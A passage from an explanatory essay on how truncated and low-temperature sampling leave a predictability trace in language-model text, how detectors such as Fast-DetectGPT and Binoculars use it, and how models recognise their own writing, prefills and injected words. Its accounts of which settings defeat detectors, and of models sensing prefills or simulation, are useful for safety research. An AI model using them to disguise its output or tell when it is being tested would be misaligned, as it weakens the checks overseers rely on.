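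Distillation helps here too, because researchers can sample the source. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At low temperatures, student models looped often even when their teachers rarely did. The students' loops therefore can't be explained by faithful copying alone, and Pipis and colleagues attribute them largely to errors in learning. Larger models tended to loop less.

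Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the models still wrote much more than they needed to. The extra randomness helped them leave loops but did not correct the predictions that had led them there. Cutting off unlikely tokens makes loops harder to leave, and can make a loop permanent if it removes every token that would have ended it.

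## How truncated and low-temperature sampling make text too predictable

Many programs that run language models change the model's probabilities to favour the likelier tokens before sampling. This usually makes the text better, but also more predictable than the model's own predictions imply, and it would leave a trace even if the model were an exact predictor.

### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

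*Temperature* is a number T that controls how even the probabilities are. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and one close to zero is effectively greedy decoding.

Suppose a model gives five possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. All five tokens can still occur, but the first now has a probability of 0.77 and the last less than 0.01.

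Truncated sampling sets some tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches p. *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps.

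| Next-token probabilities | Top-k with k = 3 | Top-p with p = 0.8 | Min-p with fraction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 tokens with 0.01 each | 3 | 80 | 100 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p because no fixed k suits every position. A k small enough to exclude bad words where few words fit will also discard good ones where many fit. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) makes a similar case for min-p, whose cutoff also depends on how certain the model is. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes min-p's benefit, reporting a new human evaluation in which it was no better than top-p or plain sampling in quality or variety.

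### Why developers discard unlikely tokens

At each position, a model gives a little probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues argue that real models give these tokens too much probability in total. Even a small total makes it likely that a long text will contain one, and the model must then continue from it. In one example, GPT-2 continued a news story about stranded whales by plain sampling and wrote of a "umidauda migration", apparently inventing a species of bird.

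Truncation can therefore bring a flawed model closer to its source. For example, the earlier model matches the two-token source except that it gives 1% of its probability to a third token, "c". Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "c", and rescaling restores the other two tokens' probabilities to exactly 0.7 and 0.3. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that the program draws only tokens the source could have produced.

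Truncation reduces variety because the cutoff also removes rare words that people do use. An exact predictor has no errors for truncation to remove, so truncation can only make its text less like the source.

### The trace an exact predictor would leave

Suppose the five probabilities above are exactly the source's at every position, and the program uses top-p sampling with p = 0.8. It keeps the first three tokens, which have a total probability of 0.85, and rescales their probabilities to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. Measured by the model's original probabilities, the average surprisal of the tokens it draws is

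$$\frac{0.5 \ln\frac{1}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.15 \ln\frac{1}{0.15}}{0.85} \approx 1.12 \text{ nats}$$

Under plain sampling it would be 1.33 nats.

Each kept token is 1/0.85 times as probable from the truncated sampler as from the source, so it adds −ln 0.85, or 0.16 nats, of evidence that the text is a sample. After 100 kept tokens in a row, the evidence favours the truncated sampler by about 11 million to one. In corpus text, about 15 of every 100 tokens would fall outside the kept set, and any one of them would rule out the truncated sampler.

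So text from an exact predictor contains strong evidence of sampling if the sampler truncates. Low temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the average surprisal in this example falls to 0.96 nats, and each token adds an average of 0.17 nats of evidence. All five tokens remain possible, so no single token can rule out low temperature, and a reader has to rely on how often each one occurs.

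Truncation also makes the text's average surprisal differ from the model's average entropy, which changes what a model could learn by comparing its text with its own predictions. Here the network still computes an entropy of 1.33 nats at each position, because the program discards tokens only after the network has run, but the sampled tokens it receives as input have an average surprisal of 1.12 nats. Mudireddy and colleagues found no such gap in text they generated with top-100 sampling, but their entropy figures excluded the same tokens as the sampler did.

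The effect can compound if the corpus already contains truncated text. Suppose one document in 1,000 came from the truncated sampler. After 100 tokens with nothing outside the kept set, an exact predictor should assign odds of about 11,000 to one that it is continuing such a document, and its predictions should be close to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. The first two now add up to more than 0.8, so top-p sampling also discards the third token, which makes the output even more predictable than the machine text in the corpus.

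#### How much real settings remove

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how often common sampling settings exclude words that people wrote. It tests five open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on fiction, Wikipedia articles and news.

| Setting | Share of the model's probability kept | Share of human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 82% | 18.8% |
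| Top-k, k = 50 | 92% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 92% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 96% | 4.7% |

The two columns add up to roughly 100%. An exact predictor would give the same result, since people would choose the discarded tokens exactly as often as the model predicts. The excluded words therefore don't have to be ones that the models predict badly. (Averages can agree even if individual predictions are wrong, so the match doesn't prove that the models are accurate.)

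If a sampler kept 92% of an exact predictor's probability at every position, a 100-token text it produced would be about 4,000 times as likely under truncated sampling as under full sampling. Truncation also affects some kinds of words more than others. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

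### How probable human text is

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, then used the same model to measure how probable the continuations were. The table shows their published perplexities, the same values converted to nats, and, in the last column, the share of texts that ended in a loop.

| Text | Perplexity | Average surprisal (nats) | Ended in a loop |
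|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 2.52 | 0.3% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 0.39 | 28.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 1.93 | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 2.33 | 0.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 2.57 | 0.4% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 3.12 | 0.2% |

Human text is much less probable than the text that beam search finds, but more probable than plain samples. The lower probability of plain samples fits the upward drift in entropy that Braverman and colleagues measured in the same family of models. Because plain samples are too surprising, mild truncation can bring their average probability close to that of human text, but stronger truncation makes them too predictable.

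Two sets of text can have the same average but different distributions. Holtzman and colleagues encountered this problem when they scored each method with a measure that combines human judgements with the probability of the text. Top-k and top-p scored nearly zero at first, even though people preferred their output, because truncation gives most possible tokens a probability of zero. The researchers had to mix some of the model's original distribution back in to get useful scores.

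"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that human text is less probable than the output of beam search because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the difference doesn't depend on it. Typical text from almost any random source is less probable than the most likely text, as the string of a hundred "a"s showed.

#### Locally typical sampling

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues tried to build typicality into the cutoff. At each position, their method computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It keeps tokens from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a chosen level.

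In the five-token example, the entropy is 1.33 nats, and the second token's surprisal, 1.61 nats, is the closest to it. At a level of 0.8, the rule keeps the same three tokens as top-p. At 0.3, it keeps only the second and third tokens and discards the most likely one. The average surprisal then rises to 1.73 nats, so this rule can make text less predictable.

The idea came from psycholinguistic research suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very little or very much information. Meister and colleagues measured the difference between the surprisal of human words and the model's entropy, and found that it was centred near zero. Earlier work had found that common sampling methods produced text that was much more probable than human text. The near-zero difference is weak evidence for the psychological theory, because the difference averages zero for text from any source if the model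 predicts that source exactly.

In their tests on story writing, typical sampling averaged human ratings of 4.13 and 4.15 at two settings, compared with 4.13 for top-p at 0.95 and 4.12 for human stories. With standard errors of 0.02, these differences are too small to mean much. Garcés Arias and colleagues later found that typical sampling and top-p excluded the same share of tokens in human-written text when both methods kept the same share of the probability.

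### Detectors that measure predictability

If machine text is too predictable, the simplest detector flags any text with low average surprisal. But some subjects are more predictable than others, so a recipe may have lower surprisal than a poem regardless of who wrote them. Two widely used detectors account for this by comparing each text's words with alternatives.

#### DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a passage with about 100 slightly altered copies of itself. To make each copy, the program hides pairs of words covering 15% of the passage, and the language model T5 fills the gaps. The program then uses the model suspected of writing the passage to measure how far the copies' log probability falls, on average, below the original's. A large fall suggests that the suspected model wrote the passage, because a model's own text tends to be more probable than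 similar wordings. For human text, the altered copies may be more or less probable than the original.

The researchers report results as *AUROC*, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen machine-written text above a randomly chosen human-written one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their main results are for text sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. On news articles from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT averaged 0.97, compared with 0.83 for average log probability alone.

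They repeated the test with top-p at 0.96 and top-k at 40. Even this light truncation made the simpler detector, average log probability, noticeably better, raising its score to 0.92 with top-p and 0.87 with top-k. DetectGPT's score rose only to 0.98 because it had little room to improve.

#### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the altered copies with a direct calculation. At each position, the scoring model already gives probabilities for every alternative token, so the program can compute the surprisal it should expect. When one model does all the work, the score is

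$$\frac{\text{total entropy} - \text{total surprisal}}{\text{standard deviation of the total surprisal}}$$

where the standard deviation is the one the model's own predictions imply. In the worked example, 100 tokens of truncated text would score about 3 on average, and corpus text about 0.

Surprisal and entropy were already familiar measures, but they work far better together. On text from five open models, the average AUROC was 0.87 for surprisal alone, 0.50 for entropy alone, and 0.99 for the combined score. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose text Bao and colleagues generated at a temperature of 0.8 and scored with smaller models, the combined score averaged 0.93. Fast-DetectGPT took four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. *FIBER*, a detector from November 2026, still uses the combined score as its main signal.

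Bao and colleagues report that text from the open models typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0. Plain samples should also score about 0 if the same model writes and scores them, because their surprisal matches the model's entropy on average. So either the sampler favoured likely tokens or a different model did the scoring. Software settings are a possible cause. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that a text-generation library's defaults can truncate more than the stated settings do, which could also affect other results described as untruncated.

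DetectGPT differs slightly because its alternatives come from T5, so plain samples from an imperfect model can score above human text even if their surprisal matches the model's entropy.

### How detection depends on the settings

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found that top-k truncation made generated text easier for classifiers to detect than plain sampling did, but harder for people. They generated text with GPT-2 from a one-word prompt and trained a separate classifier for each sampling method. On passages of 192 tokens, the classifiers were right 88% of the time for top-k at 40, 81% for top-p at 0.96 and 79% for plain sampling. University students who had practised on ten examples were right 64%, 77% and 71% of the time, respectively.

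People are more likely to notice a word that makes no sense, which top-k sampling usually prevents, than to notice that rare words are missing. When k is 40 and there is no prompt, the first token is also always one of the same 40.

#### The 2025 study of 37 settings

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested the effect more systematically. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B write a counterpart to each one under 37 settings, including plain sampling. They then tried Fast-DetectGPT, a classifier they trained themselves, and Binoculars, which divides a text's surprisal under one model by the surprisal to expect if a second model had chosen each token. Some of their AUROC figures were:

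| Setting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

An AUROC near zero means that the detector separates the texts almost perfectly but has the direction wrong. This applies to the fall from 0.99 to about 0.01 at some settings, which Dubois and colleagues describe as a drastic loss of performance. At temperatures above 1, the machine text is much more surprising than human text, and often nonsensical, so a second threshold for unusually high scores would catch it. Information is lost when the AUROC is close to 0.5, the level of guessing. Binoculars does only moderately better than guessing on top-k with k = 1,000, which removes very little and so is the closest setting in the table to plain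 sampling.

When Dubois and colleagues trained the classifier on plain samples, it still distinguished new plain samples from human texts with 96% accuracy. It must have used something other than low surprisal, and the model's prediction errors are an obvious candidate. But part of the accuracy may come from peculiarities of the human texts. When the researchers replaced the human test texts with news from another source, the accuracy of a classifier trained on a mixture of settings fell to 72% on average.

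#### A larger test in 2026

Garcés Arias and colleagues generated almost 1.9 million texts with six open models and trained classifiers to detect them using only two measurements, average log probability and the variety of word sequences. The average AUROC was about 0.97. It fell from 0.978 to 0.935 as p rose from 0.6 to 0.95, and from 0.988 to 0.924 as k rose from 1 to 15. A classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL, released in 2019, detected newer models' text almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own text. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the sampling rule, which the models share.

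Those texts may have had extra truncation from the library defaults, so the researchers also tested several rules separately on two models. With Qwen2-7B, settings that excluded fewer human words always produced text that was harder to detect. With GPT2-XL the results were mixed, and such settings sometimes produced text that was slightly easier to detect. Allowing more rare tokens may also let through more of a weaker model's mistakes.

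### Post-training without truncation

Post-training can make text more predictable even with plain sampling. If people tend to prefer answers to which the base model already gave high probability, rewarding those answers raises their probability at the expense of the rest, much as a low temperature does. In the five-token example, if a post-trained model learned the squared and rescaled probabilities, its plain samples would have the same distribution as the base model's samples at a temperature of 0.5. Their surprisal would match the post-trained model's own entropy, so only a reader who scored them with the base model would see a gap. Bao and colleagues speculate that an effect like this explains why their detector did better on ChatGPT than on the older GPT-3 (0.96 against 0.87), but the two models also received different kinds of prompt. The effect would fit the lower entropy that Asvin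 G. and Lindsey measured in OLMo-3 after post-training. Text from a post-trained model can still be hard to detect. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that a test based on likelihood alone reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on stories by GPT-5-chat with top-p at 0.96, and 0.67 at a temperature of 0.7.

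## What a model can detect about the text in its context

Truncation leaves a gap between surprisal and entropy. The network has the information to measure this gap while it writes, because it computed the predictions. The gap affects the rest of the text only if the network has learned to compare its predictions with the tokens that followed, and its later predictions depend on the result.

### What the network has to work with

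In a transformer, later positions can use the activations at every earlier position through *attention*. Those activations contain what the network computed to predict the next token, and the next position holds the token that actually followed. The network can use both to estimate how surprising each token was and how surprising a token at that position should be on average, but it has no copy of P to check these estimates against.

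Comparing surprisal with entropy can reveal truncation. In the five-token example, surprisal under top-p sampling is lower than entropy by an average of 0.21 nats per token. Under plain sampling, the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, so the total shortfall exceeds two standard deviations after about 45 tokens. Low temperature and other writers' text can also produce a gap.

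Comparing surprisal with entropy can't reveal a model's prediction errors in its own plain samples, because the two match on average, however bad the model is. If another part of the network held more accurate probabilities, training would tend to use them to improve the predictions.

A network may be able to detect an error that spans many tokens even if it couldn't avoid producing it. For example, it can detect that a press release changes the company's name halfway through if it has learned that real press releases rarely do this. Its next predictions then depend on what followed similar flaws in the corpus. The flaw might suggest a careless author, a badly copied web page or, in a recent corpus, a language model.

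If the corpus contains enough machine text, a good predictor also learns the habits of machine writers, since knowing the author helps to predict the next word. It can then compare how probable the text so far would be if a machine wrote it with how probable it would be if a person did. This likelihood ratio doesn't require P, because the model has learned to predict both kinds of text. Post-training also shows the model many examples of how the assistant writes and marks which parts of a conversation are the assistant's.

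### How a base model responds to surprise

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether surprise affects a model's later predictions. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text at several temperatures and tracked the model's entropy. As the text grew longer, the entropy fell at low temperatures, stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, and rose at a high temperature. We would expect this pattern if the model responds to the gap between surprisal and entropy, although low-temperature text may also be easier to continue for other reasons.

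A second experiment isolated the effect of one token. The researchers fixed a context in which the model's next-token distribution had entropy H, appended a token with surprisal S, and measured the entropy H′ of the following prediction. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens, and found a roughly linear relationship:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope a was similar for both the base and post-trained models on web text and for the post-trained model at the start of a chat answer. The constant β was near zero for both models on web text. Since S equals H on average under plain sampling, the formula with β near zero predicts no systematic change in the base model's entropy. In the chat case β was strongly negative, so entropy dropped even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

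To test for a causal link, researchers grouped the network's activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. Pushing activations towards the average for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the network's output, and pushing them towards the average for unsurprising tokens lowered it. The researchers also found directions in the activations that tracked entropy itself, but pushing along these changed the output entropy by only about 0.05 nats. Researchers can therefore read a quantity from a network's activations even when it has little effect on the output.

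A model can respond to surprise this way without representing who wrote the text. An exact predictor, too, would often become more confident after a run of unsurprising tokens, because a text that has been predictable so far is likely to stay predictable.

### Post-trained models on their own text

*On-policy text* is text that the model itself produced in the current context, and *off-policy text* is text that someone else put there. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on-policy than off-policy. For the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. Much of that difference may come from the formats and subjects of chat answers and web pages rather than from who wrote them.

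A better-controlled comparison used answers from five post-trained models to the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and lightning. Each model processed all the answers as assistant turns in a conversation, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable answers can't explain this, since those answers would have had the lowest entropy for every model. The difference in entropy was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion.

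The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all the answers, whoever wrote them. But the Llama answers came from the post-trained version, so this doesn't show whether a base model treats its own samples differently. The OLMo-3 experiment described earlier tested each checkpoint on its own text, and again the base model showed essentially no difference. The comparison texts came from chat models, though, so differences in style could have hidden a small effect.

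In OLMo-3 the advantage appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but it was limited to the assistant's part of the conversation. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers, then extended the advantage to text in the user's part and text with no chat format. A final stage of reinforcement learning widened it. A model can therefore acquire the advantage without practising on its own output, since neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO requires such practice.

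Lower entropy on its own text doesn't necessarily mean that a model has recognised the text as its own. Suppose post-training teaches a model to open every answer with a definition and follow it with an example. The model then predicts what comes next with more confidence after its own opening than after another model's, even if no part of the network has computed who wrote the text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey have some evidence of a deeper difference. They kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced the assistant's turns with text from a small Qwen model. The activation directions that tracked surprise and entropy on this text were nearly unrelated to those that tracked them on the model's own text. They don't know how the network makes this distinction, but suspect it combines several cues, including style and the model's earlier plans.

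#### Settling on a topic in advance

The plans are easiest to see with an open-ended request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight such prompts at a temperature of 1. For every prompt, the post-trained model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model did, and its choice of topic was largely settled before it sampled the first token.

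They then started the answer themselves with a few words such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed a choice that was still open. Haggis was one of many topics the base model might have chosen, whereas the inserted words contradicted the topic the post-trained model was about to choose.

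### Words placed in the model's mouth

*Prefilling* means writing the start of a model's answer and having the model continue it. Asvin G. and Lindsey told the post-trained Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and instructed it to answer a question and then report whether there had been one. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict "prefilled".

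The researchers then replaced the network's stored activations for the open request with those for a request that matched the prefilled topic. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas they tried, the opposite replacement could make the model report a prefill in an answer it had written freely.

The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. The explicit report therefore depends on comparing the answer with the plan stored at the question, which is a different mechanism from the one by which surprise changes the model's output entropy.

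Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a similar experiment with Claude models. The experimenter showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, the experimenter asked whether the model had meant to say that, and the model typically answered that the word was an accident.

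The experimenter then repeated the test after adding an activation pattern for "bread" at positions before the forced word. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern only during the follow-up question didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The study's proposed explanation is that some attention operations check whether an output agrees with the activations that preceded it.

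A model can detect a forced word such as "bread" much more easily than it can detect a sample, because the forced word conflicts with its prediction. A sample is drawn from that prediction, so it conflicts with it no more often than expected by chance. A model with a perfect check for such conflicts could reject other people's words, but it couldn't distinguish its own samples from corpus text that fits its predictions equally well.

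*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected less conspicuous insertions with a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. It also reports that superficial cues such as hidden formatting tags can affect such judgements.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that estimating how likely each token was would help any model predict text, which is a reason to expect base models to have some of this machinery. But the study tested base models only on a different task, detecting an activation pattern that researchers had added, and none of them detected such patterns more often than it raised false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the circuit behind that ability, found it absent in the base model, and identified preference training such as DPO as the critical stage.

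#### The label on a message

Chat models can also use the markers that show whose turn it is. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of 25 chat models when identical descriptions appeared in the assistant's, user's or system's part of a conversation. In 13 of them, the activations set the assistant's version apart from the other two. Seven of those 13 also tended to answer "you" when asked who had written the assistant's version, and none of the other 12 models did.

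The text was the same in every position, so the models could only have used the label. Copying a few components of the activations from the assistant's version into the user's version made models claim to have written the user's message too. A correct answer to "who wrote this?" in an ordinary chat may therefore be no evidence that the model can detect a trace in the writing.

### Recognising finished text

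Researchers test whether a model can recognize its own writing from the text alone by showing it a finished text and asking whether it wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, ran this test on the base and post-trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's text written for the same task, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

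| Texts | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The post-trained model beat chance by modest margins on three of the four sets, while the base model didn't beat chance on any. Surprisal doesn't explain the post-trained model's successes. In pairs of continuations, its own text was less surprising 99% of the time, but the model's judgements barely correlated with the difference in surprisal.

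The models' texts were often longer than the human ones, and before Ackerman and Panickssery equalised the lengths, both the base model and the post-trained model used length as a cue. The post-trained model correctly treated longer texts as its own, whereas the base model wrongly treated them as someone else's. They conclude that the post-trained model had learned what its own answers look like.

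They also identified a direction in the activations that responded more strongly to the model's own text than to human text. This happened in both versions, but the response correlated with the model's answer only in the post-trained one, and only weakly. Removing the direction reduced how often that model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written the text. The base model seems to have represented some of the relevant information without using it to answer the question.

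#### Why low surprisal is not enough

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up to G.'s work with Lindsey, tested whether the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B could tell if it had written a one-sentence summary. For its own summaries, at sampling temperatures up to 1, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had. For human summaries, the probability was near zero in the main test and averaged 0.16 in a separate set of 20.

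The model also gave very low probabilities to having written famous passages, such as Shakespeare's or the Declaration of Independence, even though it had memorised them and its entropy on them was very low. Predictability alone therefore does not explain which text it identified as its own.

The model labeled the base model's summaries as its own about as confidently as it did the summaries it had written. These are false positives if the test is whether this particular model wrote the text. But the model also separated the base model's summaries from human ones, which would be impossible if the two had the same distribution. This is weak evidence of prediction errors, because the test used only about 30 summaries of each kind, and human news summaries follow a house style that the base model's prompt may not have called for.

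G. next had the model write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian and a pirate. When the model answered as the ordinary assistant, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. When told to answer as a given character, it gave an average probability of 0.78 that it had written that character's summaries. The same network wrote all of these texts, so "me" in its answers refers more to a way of writing than to the network.

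Predictability still affects these judgements. The ordinary assistant was less likely to claim a character's text when the assistant's entropy on that text was much higher than that of the model playing the character. G. speculates that the network does something like a likelihood-ratio test between characters. The network could do this without P because it can produce each character's predictions itself. G. also changed the activations along a direction related to entropy. Making this change on the text before a human summary raised the probability of a false claim from 0.16 to 0.71, but making it on the summary itself never produced a false claim.

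#### Information in the activations

A trained classifier can tell a model's text from human text far better than the model can when asked. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations. Each classifier separated its model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the model could no longer see the article.

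Surprisal alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 with the article in the context. Without the article, its AUROC was about 0.5 for the three Llama models and 0.32 for Ministral. The activations must therefore encode differences that don't depend on how predictable the summary is. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) similarly found that a linear boundary in activations separates human and machine text.

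These classifiers learn from labelled examples, which the network doesn't have. Since the activations encode the whole text, a classifier may find a difference there that never affects the network's output. This may be why *Know Thyself?* (2025) found little self-recognition when it asked ten models directly whether they had written a text. Most scored below the 90% baseline for accuracy, and when they had to say which of the ten had written a text, their accuracy was close to chance.

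### Tests of base models

Asking a base model whether it wrote something is a poor test, because it answers by predicting how a document containing that question would continue. In most such documents one person is asking another, so the model could have detected a trace of sampling and still have no reason to predict "yes". *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2024 set of tests that includes recognising one's own text, found that chat models scored higher overall than their base models, but the overall score also depends partly on following instructions about oneself.

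In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to the information in their activations. The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Classifiers trained on the activations of these models and their post-trained versions had a median AUROC of about 0.83 on chat messages cut to 25 words, and 0.97 on newspaper articles. Simple word counts did at least as well, so the vocabulary contained much of the evidence.

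The base models' answers mostly did not reflect this evidence. The best result was an AUROC of about 0.88, for Gemma 3 12B on textbook summaries, but most were close to 0.5. On the chat messages, Qwen3 8B scored about 0.32, meaning it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages.

With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the AUROC of the base version of Gemma 3 4B on chat messages rose from about 0.44 to 0.63. The model could use some of the differences once it had seen which label went with them. A single rule wouldn't work for all kinds of text, since a classifier trained on the newspaper articles tended to reverse the labels on the chat messages.

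Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average, which seems to conflict with Ackerman and Panickssery's result. But Laubrock asked about AI text in general, while Ackerman and Panickssery asked about the model's own text. Post-training may teach a model the features of its own answers without teaching it that those features are signs of AI writing. Even a strong chat model has difficulty recognising its own text when that text imitates casual messages. In pilot tests, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

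The AI texts in Laubrock's experiments came from chat assistants, so the experiments tested knowledge of how assistants write. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram often rated base-model text as overwhelmingly human, but not text from the corresponding post-trained models. A base model that had learned chatbot mannerisms from its corpus would likewise detect few of them in its own writing.

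A detector trained on patterns of surprisal can still recognise such text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports 97.33% accuracy on text from a base model, but the test mixed temperatures and top-p settings, so some of the signal may come from the sampling rule. The detector was also trained on labelled samples from the same base model. Next-token training would teach a base model to detect these patterns only if its corpus contained text with them and detecting them helped it predict the next token.

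## Whether characters who say they are generated have noticed anything

Characters in machine-written stories sometimes say that their world is a simulation, or that a language model is writing them. They are right, but a model can produce such lines without having detected anything, because people also write stories in which characters say this.

### The reports

When janus reported that larger models become aware that they are generating text, the commenter Matt Goldenberg asked for examples. Goldenberg would be very surprised if a model wrote that it was a language model without being told so in a prompt or steered there. Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, had seen the same thing as janus but wasn't allowed to share the outputs. Ali first saw it while choosing among a model's continuations, without deliberately steering towards it, and expected it to still appear in an experiment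 that chose them at random. Goldenberg agreed that such an experiment would be enough. janus replied that many users of base models had noticed it, and that a research group under janus's guidance was trying to measure it. This was in July 2023, and the group doesn't seem to have published a measurement.

In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Alexander (2022) relays janus's account of how these remarks come about. GPT-3 is writing a story set in Victorian times and mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. It keeps predicting what comes next as usual, but now from a text that includes the phone. A human author who put a phone in a Victorian story was probably writing science fiction or a dream sequence, so the model makes the scene a dream or a simulation, and the characters start to discuss what is wrong with their world.

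Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar inference by a model that has to continue a video. If the video subtly violates the laws of physics, the model might infer that it comes from an animated film. The researchers also consider what happens when simulated people notice such flaws. Every simulation has some inaccuracies, so a simulated person could find one and realize that they are simulated. The model could prevent this by writing people who overlook the flaws, since it controls what they think. But the researchers suspect that this would make the simulation harder to keep accurate. For example, a simulated Victorian who overlooked a cell phone would be unrealistic, because a real one would be astonished by it.

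*Situational awareness example* (Chakrabarti, 2023) collects sessions with code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model. In one session, two characters discuss a lawsuit that future beings have brought against the designers of an AI that destroyed all life on Earth. The prompt doesn't mention simulation, but in one branch the characters decide they are in a simulation, then mostly argue about whether that is true. In another session, the prompt states that the characters are simulated.

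Chakrabarti had the impression that characters rarely followed up on the discovery unless the user pushed them, but says the sessions were not rigorous enough to be called experiments. According to the notes, the corpus is also full of stories about simulated worlds, so it may not be surprising that many conversations end up on that subject.

### What the users select

Most of these reports come from people using Loom, a program janus developed that arranges a model's continuations as a branching tree. The user reads several and chooses one to extend.

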